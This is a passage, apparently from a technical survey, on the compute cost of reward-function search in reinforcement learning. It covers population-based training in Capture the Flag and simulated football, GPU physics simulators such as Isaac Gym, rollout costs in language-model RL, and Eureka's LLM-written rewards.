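If a full run is 500,000 steps on the ant or hopper, a grid run is 0.005 of a full run (f). Testing 26,000 programs in five trials each therefore took the compute of at most 650 full runs (N × S × f = 26,000 × 5 × 0.005), and early stopping reduced this by an unknown amount. The tests on the moon lander and acrobot add about 700 full runs, the search for the mixing formula adds about 190 if each formula had one trial, and the final tests add 64. The total is roughly 1,600 full runs, compared with 104,000 for running all 52,000 programs twice on the ant.

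These ratios compare steps, but a step takes a different amount of computing in the grid than in the physics simulators. They are also right only if the stated run lengths include all the parallel copies of an agent. Even so, checking the candidates on harder tasks probably took about as much computing as finding them. The two GPU-weeks that Alet and colleagues report in total is barely more than the 13 GPU-days of the grid search, so it seems to leave out most of the checking.

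Alet and colleagues argue that a general reward can justify a search that uses a lot of compute, because many later agents can use the reward. If a search took as much compute as 1,600 training runs, spreading it over 1,600 later runs would add the compute of one extra run to each. But the designer of an ant or hopper agent could have used a published curiosity method with equal success and no search. The navigation weights gave a larger gain on at least one task, but they suit a particular robot and task, so the compute used to find them can be spread over fewer later runs.

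## Capture the Flag: evolving reward weights within one training run

The searches at Google and MIT started a new agent for every candidate reward. Population-based training instead tries new rewards on agents that are already partly trained. It trains a few dozen agents at once, periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones, and gives the copies slightly different settings. Sorg and colleagues had also changed a reward during an agent's life, but their method needs an agent that plans with a model. Population-based training needs only the agents' scores, so it works with any learner.

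DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the method to evolve rewards for agents that play Capture the Flag in a first-person video game. The search took about as much compute as 30 training runs, which was enough to try thousands of rewards for a short time each.

### The training cycle

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method as a way to tune any setting that affects training. Each agent has its own neural network and its own settings, and it repeats this cycle:

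1. The agent trains with its current settings, for 1 to 10 million steps in the reinforcement learning experiments.
2. The algorithm scores the agent on its last ten episodes.
3. If the agent is among the worst 20% of the population, it copies the network and settings of a random agent from the best 20%.
4. After copying, it multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
5. It continues training from the copied network.

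The agents do not have to wait for one another. In another version of step 3, an agent compares itself with one random member of the population and copies that member only if a statistical test confirms that it is better.

A toy problem in the paper has the same structure as reward design. Two numbers, x and y, both start at 0.9, and the aim is to maximise a score:

> score = 1.2 − (x² + y²)

The learner cannot optimise this score directly. It optimises a stand-in, 1.2 − (a·x² + b·y²), in which a and b act as reward weights. One worker has a = 1 and b = 0, and the other has the reverse. On its own, each worker brings either x or y to zero, leaves the other unchanged, and ends with a score of about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the better one's values of x and y every four updates and slightly changes its own weights, the pair reaches the best possible score of 1.2, because a learner that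 follows one stand-in and then the other can bring both x and y to zero. Most of the improvement came from the copying, and changing the weights added only a little.

On 15 tasks in three-dimensional mazes, populations of 40 agents whose settings changed during training averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 agents that kept their random settings. On four Atari games, where the settings included the weight of an internal reward, the average rose from 147% to 181%. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, while 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains.

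### Thirteen events and their rewards

In Capture the Flag, two teams each try to take the other's flag and carry it back to their own base. A tagged player drops the flag and is sent back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play this game in a modified Quake III Arena, with two players on each team and randomly generated maps. *Science* later published the work, according to the DeepMind post *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019).

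The task score is winning, but an agent takes 4,500 actions in a game and learns the result only at the end. Agents whose only reward was the result learned nothing. The researchers therefore used 13 events for which the game records points, and gave each agent a table that turns every event into a reward. Quake's own scoring system served as the comparison:

| Event | Quake's points | Sign of the evolved reward |
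| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| Agent tags another opponent | 1 | + |
| Agent picks up the flag | 1 | + |
| Agent returns the flag | 1 | + |
| Teammate picks up or returns the flag (two events) | 0 | + |
| Opponents that capture, pick up or return the flag (three events) | 0 | − |
| Opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag (two events) | 0 | − |

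The researchers chose whether each event's reward was positive or negative, and each agent started with random reward sizes between 0.1 and 10. Evolution changed a reward only by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2, so it could adjust how much each event counted but could never turn a bonus into a penalty.

The population had 30 agents. For each game, the algorithm picked one agent at random and added three others, preferably of similar skill, as teammates and opponents. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's policy to collect more of its own internal reward. The algorithm tracked skill with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and estimate the chance of winning from past results.

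The algorithm periodically compared an agent with another in the population. The losing agent copied the better one's policy, reward table and learning settings if the estimated chance of winning met a 70% threshold. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of increasing or decreasing by a fifth. The agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change again. Over the full run, each agent played about 450,000 games, or 2 billion steps.

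Early in training, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture roughly doubled. Agents also defended their home base more often late in training. By the end, they won more often than strong human players, and a team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents.

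### How much the evolved rewards helped

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained a population with Quake's points in place of evolved rewards and left the rest of the set-up unchanged. They report flag counts for a simpler game called fetch, which has the same maps and two teammates but no opponents. None of these agents had trained on it:

| Training | Reward | Flags per game |
| --- | --- | --- |
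| One agent playing against itself | Quake's points | 9 |
| Population | Quake's points | 14 |
| Population | Evolved | 23 |
| Population, with a network that works at two time scales | Evolved | 37 |

Evolving the rewards added nine flags, more than the population alone added but fewer than the better network did. Fetch is an incomplete test because it has no opponents, so the rewards for tagging and conceding have no use. The agent with all the components also performed best in tournaments of the full game.

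The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reward evolution. Quake's points are meant to rank players on a scoreboard, and they include no penalty for conceding a capture. A fixed table tuned by hand could well have narrowed the difference. The study also has no population that kept its random starting rewards, so some of the nine flags may come from having a reward for every event, or from picking the best of 30 random tables, rather than from changing the rewards during training.

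### Shaping rewards in simulated football

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method for two-a-side football in a physics simulator. Its agents are rewarded for scoring, for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, and penalised for conceding. The two rewards for movement are shaping rewards, which give an agent something to learn from before it can score. Unlike the shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, they can change which policy is best, so an agent with too large a reward for approaching the ball will just chase it.

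In the most elaborate version, every reward has its own weight α and its own discount factor γ:

> return = Σⱼ αⱼ · ( rⱼ,₀ + γⱼ·rⱼ,₁ + γⱼ²·rⱼ,₂ + … )

The sum runs over the four rewards. With separate discount factors, an agent can plan far ahead for goals but only a few moments ahead for approaching the ball, and the population evolved in that direction. Agents with separate discount factors learned faster than those with a single shared one, but ended up slightly worse against the researchers' fixed test teams.

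The 32 agents first trained for 2 billion frames (steps of experience) without copying each other. After that, each agent became eligible for replacement every 400 million frames, and it copied another agent if its expected win rate against that agent was below 47%. It copied the other agent's whole network, but copied each setting, including the reward weights, with a probability of one half.

The weight for approaching the ball soon fell, and the agents chased the ball less. The penalty for conceding fell almost to zero early in training and rose again towards the end. Passes over more than ten metres became much more common, although no reward was given specifically for passing.

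More reward terms do not necessarily help. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), humanoid players trained with extra shaping rewards meant to encourage teamwork played worse overall than players trained without them, and moved the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. The paper suggests that a population of 16 may have been too small to tune so many weights. Population-based training saves training runs, but each extra weight still enlarges the space that the same few agents must explore.

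### The cost of a population

Training a population of P agents takes about P times the compute of one full run, however many rewards the population tries. A conventional search that trains a new agent in full for each of N candidate rewards takes N times the compute of one full run. The population also needs no separate final run, because its best agent is already trained. If there are enough machines to train all the agents at once, the search finishes in about the time of a single run.

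In Capture the Flag, 30 agents trained for 2 billion steps each, or 60 billion in total. This took 30 times the compute of training one agent, compared with 80 times for a search by Ma and colleagues and up to 1,000 times for Google's navigation search. Agents played at least 1,000 games between changes, so each could change at most 450 times, and the population at most 13,500 times. If each of the 13 rewards had a separate 5% chance of changing, the whole reward table would have stayed the same about half of those times, leaving at most about 6,600 new tables. The real number was probably much lower, since only losing agents copied other agents.

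Trying 6,600 tables with full runs would use 220 times as much compute as the population does. The population uses less because a new table may get as few as 1,000 games, about 0.2% of a full run, before the next comparison. Such a short trial can reveal a difference only because of the warm start. The agent can already play, so a better reward may soon lead to more wins, whereas an untrained agent would still be close to random after 1,000 games.

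*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports that training one simulated ant or humanoid agent took 3.2 TPU core-days and training a population of 50 took 160, plus a great deal of CPU time for the simulation.

The designer must also store P networks and the optimiser's data for each, which hardly matters for game agents but does for large language models. *PopuLoRA* (2026) saves memory by giving each member of a language-model population its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model, but every member still has to generate and learn from its own answers. The adapters evolve, but their rewards come from automatic checks and from how often matched opponents fail, not from evolved reward weights. Reward searches for small language models have also used a simpler scheme that picks one reward per round.

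### Separating the reward from the training history

Population training produces a trained agent whose reward changed many times during training, whereas a conventional search produces a reward function that anyone can use to train a new agent. The population's last reward table may work poorly for an untrained agent. In football, it gives relatively little for approaching the ball, and rewarding that behavior helped the agents get started.

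The 2017 experiments support this concern for learning settings. Jaderberg and colleagues trained maze agents with a population's final settings held constant, and these agents did worse than the population. Much of the benefit came from changing the settings during training.

One could instead trace the winner's ancestors through each copy to recover the whole schedule, then train a new agent on it. Dalibard and Jaderberg did this for learning rates in image classification, and the new networks performed about as well as the originals. The two game studies describe no such test for rewards. It would be harder because each change of reward suited an agent at a certain skill level, facing opponents that were also changing. A new agent might reach that level earlier or later in training, or meet different opponents.

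It is also hard to tell how much of a win comes from the reward. An agent with a new reward table may beat another because its table is better or because it inherited a better network. If the network is the reason, the table still spreads through the population with it. In the maze experiments, copying networks without tuning any settings improved performance somewhat, and combining copying with tuning worked best.

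Liu and colleagues partly checked this by repeating one football experiment with three seeds. They reasoned that a setting that matters should evolve the same way each time, while an unimportant one should drift. The learning rate of the part of the network that predicts future reward passed this test, as did the setting that encourages varied actions. They make no such claim about the reward weights.

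A cleaner test would give several copies of one network different reward tables and train each copy to the end with several seeds. That would measure the effect of the reward from that point on, but it would require the separate runs that the population was meant to avoid.

### Greedy selection and a remedy

Population-based training is greedy, meaning it selects whatever has the best score now. A change that helps at first but does harm later can spread through the population before the harm appears. Jaderberg and colleagues list this among the limitations of their Capture the Flag work. It is a case of short-horizon bias, which favors choices that look good early in training over those that give the best final results.

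The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network, is a clear example. Lowering it usually brings a quick gain in accuracy, but the best schedules keep it high for much of training. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, ordinary population-based training lowered it too early. When Dalibard and Jaderberg trained new networks on the schedules it found, the networks reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

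The football agents' penalty for conceding could have followed the same pattern. Learning attack before defence may have been useful, or dropping the penalty may have won a few more matches early on, a mistake the population later had to correct. The curves look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require a comparison with agents that kept the penalty.

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. Selection in the first group still uses the current score. Selection in the second is meant to find networks that will do well once they switch to the first group's settings. To judge a network in the second group, a separate worker called an evaluator copies it, trains the copy with settings from the first group, and records how fast the copy improves. If the copy improves significantly faster than the first-group agent whose settings it uses,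 the copy's network replaces that agent's. A third or fourth group can prepare networks for the one before it in the same way.

A weak network may improve quickly just because it has more left to learn. The method therefore compares two evaluators over stretches of training where their scores are similar. It assumes that if two networks have similar scores and settings, the one that improves faster will end up better.

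FIRE PBT used 50 workers, the same number as ordinary population-based training, with 32 in the four groups and 18 as evaluators. It found learning-rate schedules that reached 76.5%, almost the same as the hand-tuned one. On the simulated ant and humanoid, it learned faster and scored higher than both ordinary population-based training and random search, in three repetitions of each.

The ant and humanoid agents trained for 6 billion steps, with selection every 60 million, or 1% of the run. An evaluator could train for about 600 million steps before it had to show progress. That is roughly ten times the selection interval but only a tenth of the run, so a reward whose advantage appears only late in training could still lose.

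Dalibard and Jaderberg tuned only learning settings. Applied to rewards, their method would measure whether training on one reward prepares an agent to learn quickly from the next, as it must in a good sequence of rewards. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) addresses greediness differently, by letting groups within the population evolve at different frequencies, so that some choices are evaluated over a longer period.

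### Populations in recent robotics

*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) applied population-based training to simulated robot arms with many-fingered hands, and reports that it did much better than ordinary training at grasping, throwing and turning objects. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the largest run took 0.32 trillion environment steps, with populations of up to 32 agents. The survey found no other use of the method in the literature it covers. The robot simulation framework *Isaac Lab* (2025) now includes a version of the method that designers can apply to their own tasks.

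*ADEPT* (2026) uses a population to train a robot hand to turn objects, but it searches over the settings of the learning algorithm and the curriculum, which makes the task harder as the policy improves. It ranks policies by success rate rather than the reward they collect. A population that evolves reward weights has to do the same, because an agent could otherwise move up the ranking just by doubling all its weights.

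*ADEPT* also copies networks more selectively. A low-ranked policy that is close behind the leader keeps its own network and gets only new settings, while one far behind also gets a copy of a better network. If applied to reward weights, this rule would allow some new rewards to be evaluated without the help of a copied network.

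## Isaac Gym and its successors: physics simulation on the GPU

Population-based training saves compute by trying many rewards within one set of runs. Another option is to make each run faster. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym (2021) runs the whole training loop for simulated robots, including the physics, on a single GPU, which cut some training times from more than a day to minutes. The final policy trains faster too, so a search still uses the same multiple of the compute needed to train that policy. But if a run takes six minutes, one GPU can test eighty candidate rewards in eight hours. Ma and colleagues' search relied on this speed.

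### Physics on CPUs, learning on GPUs

A physics simulator calculates the forces at a robot's joints and points of contact, and how each part moves over the next few milliseconds. Most simulators used to run on CPUs, a computer's general-purpose processors. In the simplest set-up, each processor thread runs one environment, so a 64-core machine with two threads per core can run up to 128 at once, and running more takes a cluster. In 2018, OpenAI spent 30 hours training a simulated robot hand to turn a cube, using 384 machines with 6,144 CPU cores in total, plus eight GPUs for the learning.

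The policy network ran on a GPU, while the CPU simulated the motion and calculated observations and rewards. At every step, the CPU sent the observations and rewards to the GPU, and the GPU sent back the network's chosen actions. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such transfers can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own processing. An earlier NVIDIA system had already put the physics on a GPU, but it still calculated observations and rewards on the CPU, so data still had to be copied between the two.

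*Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) removed the copying. Its simulator runs thousands of copies of an environment in one scene and keeps the results in GPU memory, in large arrays that cover all the copies. The reward function uses these arrays to score every robot at once, and the policy network reads the same arrays and writes its actions back to them. On one A100 GPU, Isaac Gym reached 700,000 environment steps per second for the simulated ant, 200,000 for a humanoid and 150,000 for the robot hand. The longest humanoid runs in Faust and colleagues' reward search had 158.4 million steps each, which would take about 13 minutes to simulate at 200,000 steps per second.

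| Task | Isaac Gym, one GPU | Earlier set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid imitating recorded motion | 6 minutes | 30 hours on 16 CPU cores |
| Hand turning a cube | under 1 hour | 30 hours on 6,144 cores and 8 GPUs |
| Hand turning a cube, policy with memory | about 6 hours | about 17 hours on the same cluster |

The comparisons for the hand are rough because Makoviychuk and colleagues used a different reward, left out two of OpenAI's simulated imperfections (delayed actions and slack in the motors), and did not test the policy on a real hand. Training the policy with memory was only about three times as fast as OpenAI's run, although it needed one GPU instead of a cluster.

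### A walking robot in twenty minutes

Rudin and colleagues used Isaac Gym to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk over slopes, stairs and obstacles. They simulated 4,096 robots at once. Each robot took 24 steps, the algorithm updated the shared policy from all 98,304 steps, and this cycle repeated 1,500 times. The full run of about 147 million steps, equal to 34 days of experience for a single robot, took under 20 minutes on one workstation GPU. Training on flat ground took under four minutes. Earlier work on comparable walking tasks reported 12 to 120 hours of training. The new policy also worked on the real robot.

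Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of simulated robots up to about 4,000, and more slowly after that. If the number of steps per update stays fixed, adding robots means fewer consecutive steps from each, and learning got worse when each robot contributed less than about half a second of motion per update.

The researchers still tuned the weights of the reward's nine terms by hand. Early policies walked, but some dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low. With runs this short, a person can correct such faults several times in an afternoon, and an automatic search can try dozens of corrections in a day.

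### Newer simulators

NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym is *Isaac Lab*. On eight GPUs, it reached over 900,000 steps per second on a task where a robot hand and arm grasp and lift objects, and over 1.6 million on one where an arm opens a drawer. The grasping figure is about 113,000 per GPU, compared with Isaac Gym's 150,000 for the cube-turning hand. These two figures are weak evidence of which simulator is faster, because the tasks and chips differ and, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out, only Isaac Lab's figure includes the time for learning.

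Other recent systems use MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version of the MuJoCo simulator. *mjlab* (2026), a training framework built on it, stores the state of thousands of simulations in one data object. MuJoCo Warp is also part of Newton, a physics engine by NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research that reached version 1.0 in March 2026, as Çelebi (2026) reports. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* claims that the test version was up to 313 times as fast as MJX, an older GPU version of MuJoCo, but only up to 65% faster than Isaac Lab's existing engine on tasks where a hand moves an object. The second figure is the relevant one for existing Isaac Lab users. Newton was still an experimental option in Isaac Lab in July 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Which simulation frameworks integrate the Newton physics engine*.

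### When learning takes most of the time

An inner run consists of simulation and learning. *FlashSAC* (2026) measures them separately, because the simulator sets the first and the learning algorithm the second:

> time of an inner run = simulation time + learning time

If one part takes a share p of the run and becomes k times as fast, the whole run speeds up by

> 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If simulation takes a fraction p of training time, making it k times faster cannot speed up training by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p), however large k is. The aircraft simulator *FALCON-S* (2026) is already close to that limit. It runs 19.5 million steps per second on a GPU, compared with 10,000 on a 16-core CPU, and simulation takes less than 10% of training time. Even an infinitely fast simulator would therefore shorten training by less than 10%.

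Further savings have to come from the learning algorithm. Most robot training uses PPO, which discards its experience after each update. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) sped up an algorithm that stores and reuses experience. It solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one A100, while earlier algorithms had failed many of the benchmark's tasks after 48 hours. HumanoidBench has no GPU simulation, so this gain came from the learning algorithm and from running many CPU simulations in parallel. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) used GPU simulation to train humanoids to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes on one consumer GPU.

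Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, cut this further by training a world model, a network that predicts how the robot will move. XSoma, their method for walking, improves the policy mostly inside these predictions, which an H100 GPU produces about 65 times as fast as it runs the physics. On one H100, the policy met a set standard for following speed commands after 2.5 minutes, compared with about 9.5 minutes for FastSAC, one of the two algorithms behind the 15-minute result. Updating the policy still takes about 70% of XSoma's time. Four GPUs reduce the time to 0.77 minutes but use 3.1 GPU-minutes in total, so a search with four GPUs would test more rewards by training each candidate on a single GPU.

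A faster learner can change which reward is best. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid with a reward tuned for PPO. It walked naturally when trained with PPO, but with abrupt arm movements when trained with FastTD3. Stronger penalties fixed the gait for FastTD3, but with them PPO learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly. This is one informal comparison on one kind of task, but the gridworld papers did not test whether a reward chosen for one learner works for another.

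XSoma would restrict a search more. It learns by calculating how small changes in the robot's motion change the reward, so a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise would give it no gradient to learn from. It also optimizes reward over only about one second, with no estimate of reward beyond that. A search that used it for inner runs would reject candidate rewards that depend on later outcomes, even if PPO could learn from them.

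### Candidates per GPU-day

Dividing a day by the length of a run gives the number of candidates that a search can test with one seed each:

| Task and method | Hardware | Time per run | Runs per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand turning a cube, OpenAI | 6,144 CPU cores, 8 GPUs | 30 hours | 0.8 |
| Hand turning a cube, Isaac Gym | 1 GPU | under 1 hour | over 24 |
| Humanoid imitating motion, CPU simulation | 16 CPU cores | 30 hours | 0.8 |
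| Humanoid imitating motion, Isaac Gym | 1 GPU | 6 minutes | 240 |
| Four-legged robot on rough ground, Isaac Gym | 1 GPU | 20 minutes | 72 |
| Humanoid on rough ground, Seo and colleagues | 1 GPU | 15 minutes | 96 |
| Humanoid on rough ground, XSoma | 1 GPU | 2.5 minutes | 576 |

Testing 80 rewards for the cube task would have occupied OpenAI's whole cluster for 100 days. With Isaac Gym, it takes a little over three days on one GPU. One run used to take ten GPU-days plus about 184,000 core-hours of simulation, and now takes less than one GPU-hour.

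The figure for XSoma is too high for a real search. Bohlinger and Peters don't count start-up, which takes 20 to 40 seconds if the computer has kept the compiled program from an earlier run, and up to about three minutes otherwise. A candidate with new reward code would probably need compiling again, and a three-minute start-up, which is longer than the 2.5-minute run, would lower the number to about 260 candidates a day. XSoma also continued to improve after it met the standard, so someone who wants the most accurate policy would need to train for longer than 2.5 minutes.

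Published reward searches have not reached these rates. Those from 2026 described earlier took between 11 minutes and over two hours per candidate.

### Contacts, cameras and simulators on CPUs

GPUs are fastest when they do the same calculation on many items at once. Contacts make this harder because they appear and disappear at different moments in each environment, and a hand turning an object makes and breaks them constantly. Rudin and colleagues found that contacts took up a large part of simulation time even for walking. They reduced that time by letting only the robot's feet, shanks, knees and base collide. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) likewise used very simple collision shapes when it reached 340,000 steps per second for a humanoid. Such simplifications limit the reward, which cannot penalise contacts that are not simulated.

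Difficult hand tasks also need more training. In Isaac Lab, population-based training on a task that involves reorienting and moving an object took eight workers, each with one or two GPUs, about 16 hours. That is 128 to 256 GPU-hours, so one GPU-day covers less than a fifth of the run.

If robots use cameras, the simulator must also render an image for each robot, which in Isaac Lab usually takes more computation than the physics. The most realistic cameras ran out of memory above 48 at once, while a version that renders all the views as tiles of one large image supports several thousand. Designers can avoid some of the rendering by first training a teacher policy on exact positions from the simulator, then training a student to imitate the teacher from images. A reward search could train only teachers and render images only for one final student, as long as the winning behaviour doesn't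 depend on information that the cameras miss.

A single component left on the CPU can slow all of training. *Network-in-the-Loop at Scale* (2026) trains robots that communicate over a simulated 5G network. With both the network and the physics simulated on the GPU, training ran at about 1.28 million robot-steps per second. The estimated rate for a standard CPU network simulator is about 15,500, although that simulator models far more detail.

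CPUs are not always slower, however. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots in large batches on a 16-core CPU and trained the policies on a GPU. With PPO, which needs new experience before each update, one task took about 109 minutes, compared with 111 to 120 for mjlab's GPU simulation. With algorithms that can simulate and learn at the same time, training was 3 to 10 times as fast as in the systems it was compared with, partly because simulation and learning no longer competed for the same GPU. The advantage of CPU simulation was clearer in tasks with complex contacts. These are the developers' own tests on one workstation, but they suggest that some of the gain credited to GPU physics came from simulating in batches and avoiding delays between parts of the system, both of which older CPU systems did poorly.

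### Why language models have no equivalent speed-up

In robot training, the simulator was the slow part, and the policy was small. FastTD3's policy network has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, so choosing actions for thousands of robots takes very little time. When reinforcement learning trains a language model on mathematics problems, the environment does little more than check the answer. In one stage of training for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a reasoning model for Cantonese, calculating rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 updates. Most of the time usually goes into generating the model's words, which are the policy's actions.

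The model has to write an answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the GPU must read the model's weights from memory, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the speed of that memory as the main limit on generation. Every update also changes the policy, so the model has to write new answers each time, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

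The main stage of training for CantoneseLLM v2 shows how the time divides:

| Model | Median time per update | Time generating text | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters | 462 seconds | 373 seconds | 81% |
| 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion active per token | 889 seconds | 770 seconds | 87% |

Other measurements of generation's share of the time vary with the length of the answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for code and 91% for mathematics with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. In the short first stage for CantoneseLLM v2, generation took only 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger.

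Batching helps less with language models than with robots, because answers differ in length. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that 99% of answers finished within about 30 seconds, but the last one took 123 seconds. Under the usual scheme, the update cannot start until every answer is finished, and most of the GPU's capacity goes unused during the wait.

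Language-model training already runs on GPUs, so it has no slow component to move there, but researchers can still speed up generation. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) tests a method in which a small, fast predictor drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. Generation became 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast with no visible loss of accuracy, and whole updates became 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast. By the formula above, even instant generation would make the main stage for CantoneseLLM v2 only 5.2 times as fast for the smaller model and 7.5 times as fast for the larger, whereas Isaac Gym made the imitating humanoid's training 300 times as fast.

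The main stage for the larger model took 1,223 GPU-hours, or about 51 GPU-days. Testing 80 rewards at that length would take about 98,000 GPU-hours, or 11 years on a single GPU. The first stage for the smaller model took 11 GPU-hours, so 80 such runs would take about 37 days on a single GPU.

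## Eureka: a language model writes the candidate rewards

Faust and colleagues tuned the weights of reward terms that people had written, and trained up to 1,000 agents per search. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 writes the whole reward as a short program, so the search can use terms that no person thought of. Each search trains only 80 agents, which is enough because GPT-4's first programs are already plausible and it revises them using figures from training.

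### One search from start to finish

GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, general advice on writing rewards, and part of the environment's source code. A script cuts the code down to the lines that define what the agent observes, such as joint angles and the position of an object. GPT-4 must return the total reward and also the value of each term in it. The search then repeats this cycle:

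1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently from the same prompt.
2. The search trains one policy on each program that runs, using PPO with the benchmark's default settings and one seed.
3. It computes every policy's task score and picks the reward with the highest.
4. It summarises that policy's training in text, listing the task score and the value of each reward term at regular intervals.
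5. GPT-4 reads the reward and the summary, and writes 16 new programs.

After five rounds, the search returns the reward with the highest score from any round. But the prompt includes only the best reward from the latest round, so if a round goes badly, GPT-4 has to work from a worse reward than it had before.

Sampling 16 programs also protects against faulty code. If each program fails independently with probability q, all of them fail with probability q¹⁶, which is 1 in 65,536 when q is one half. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

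The summary can show which reward term is causing a problem. In one search for a running humanoid, the term for upright posture stayed at about 3.3 throughout training, so GPT-4 rescaled it, reduced the weight on speed and added a penalty for effort. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues reduced the summary to the task score alone, the average normalised score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. The full summary needs no extra training because it only records what happened in runs the search has already completed.

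A higher score does not prove that GPT-4 understood the problem. For a simulated hand that turns an object, it added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

> penalty = exp( −10 × (speed − 5) ) if speed > 5, otherwise 0

This penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold and almost zero at a speed of 6, so it barely affects fast spinning. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each reward had only one training run, so the rise could be luck, or the penalty could have helped for some other reason.

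### 400 training runs per task

Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each of 29 tasks, for a total of 145 searches and 11,600 candidate rewards. Fewer training runs finished because some programs failed. They then trained five more policies on each final reward to evaluate it. These counts exclude the runs for the comparison methods and ablations.

The main results use the best of the five searches on each task, so their cost ratio is 400, compared with 80 for a single search.

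All experiments ran on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. Each search took less than a day, or at most 192 GPU-hours, which is at most 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate. One training run needs at most 8 GB of GPU memory, so several can share a GPU. Ma and colleagues state that four older V100s would be enough for a search.

### Results in 2023

Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym and ranged from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robot hand. The other 20, from a benchmark called Dexterity, required a pair of robot hands to do things like pour from a kettle or open scissors. Eureka compared its rewards with those the benchmarks' designers had written.

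Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. On the other five they did worse. The paper's headline claim that Eureka outperforms experts on 83% of tasks corresponds to these 24 out of 29, so it appears to count ties as wins. The average improvement was 52% on a normalised scale:

> normalised score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

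Here "sparse" is the score of an agent trained on the task score alone. Ma and colleagues limited each task's value to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few values were very large, including 11.98 for one reward for opening a cabinet drawer.

The training settings favoured the human rewards because the benchmark designers had tuned the settings for them. Eureka had the advantage of choosing from up to 400 tested candidates, and a person writing a reward would rarely try that many.

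*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran Eureka on six of the Isaac tasks with 80 candidates and a newer language model, Qwen3-Max. Eureka beat the human reward on four tasks, did slightly worse on a walking robot and did clearly worse on turning an object with the Shadow Hand, where it scored 4.9 against the human reward's 6.9. With GPT-5.4, it scored 7.9 on the hand task. The 2023 results may have looked more consistent partly because each was the best of five searches.

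### Revising rewards or sampling more of them

To test whether revision matters, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 rewards from the first prompt, without feedback. The best of these did worse on both benchmarks than Eureka after two rounds of 16. Ma and colleagues did not compare a full search of five rounds with 80 rewards written without feedback, so the benefit of revision over all five rounds is less certain.

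Chang and colleagues give more detail for their own method, R²E. It keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three kinds of instruction: try something new, carefully refine the best reward, or combine two good ones. They varied both the number of rounds and the number of candidates in each:

| Candidates | Rounds × candidates per round | Ant, speed | AllegroHand, score | Pen, success |
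| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1 × 16 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 20 | 5 × 4 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 60% |
| 40 | 5 × 8 | 6.6 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 48 | 3 × 16 | 5.8 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 80 | 5 × 16 | 7.3 | 23.4 | 90% |
| 112 | 7 × 16 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 92% |
| 120 | 5 × 24 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 95% |

AllegroHand is another robot hand that turns an object, and in Pen two hands pull the cap off a pen. Forty candidates in five rounds did better than 48 in three rounds on all three tasks, though on AllegroHand the difference is well within the variation between seeds. Smaller rounds may therefore save compute, but running more of them takes longer if GPUs are plentiful.

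### What the language model changes in the cost

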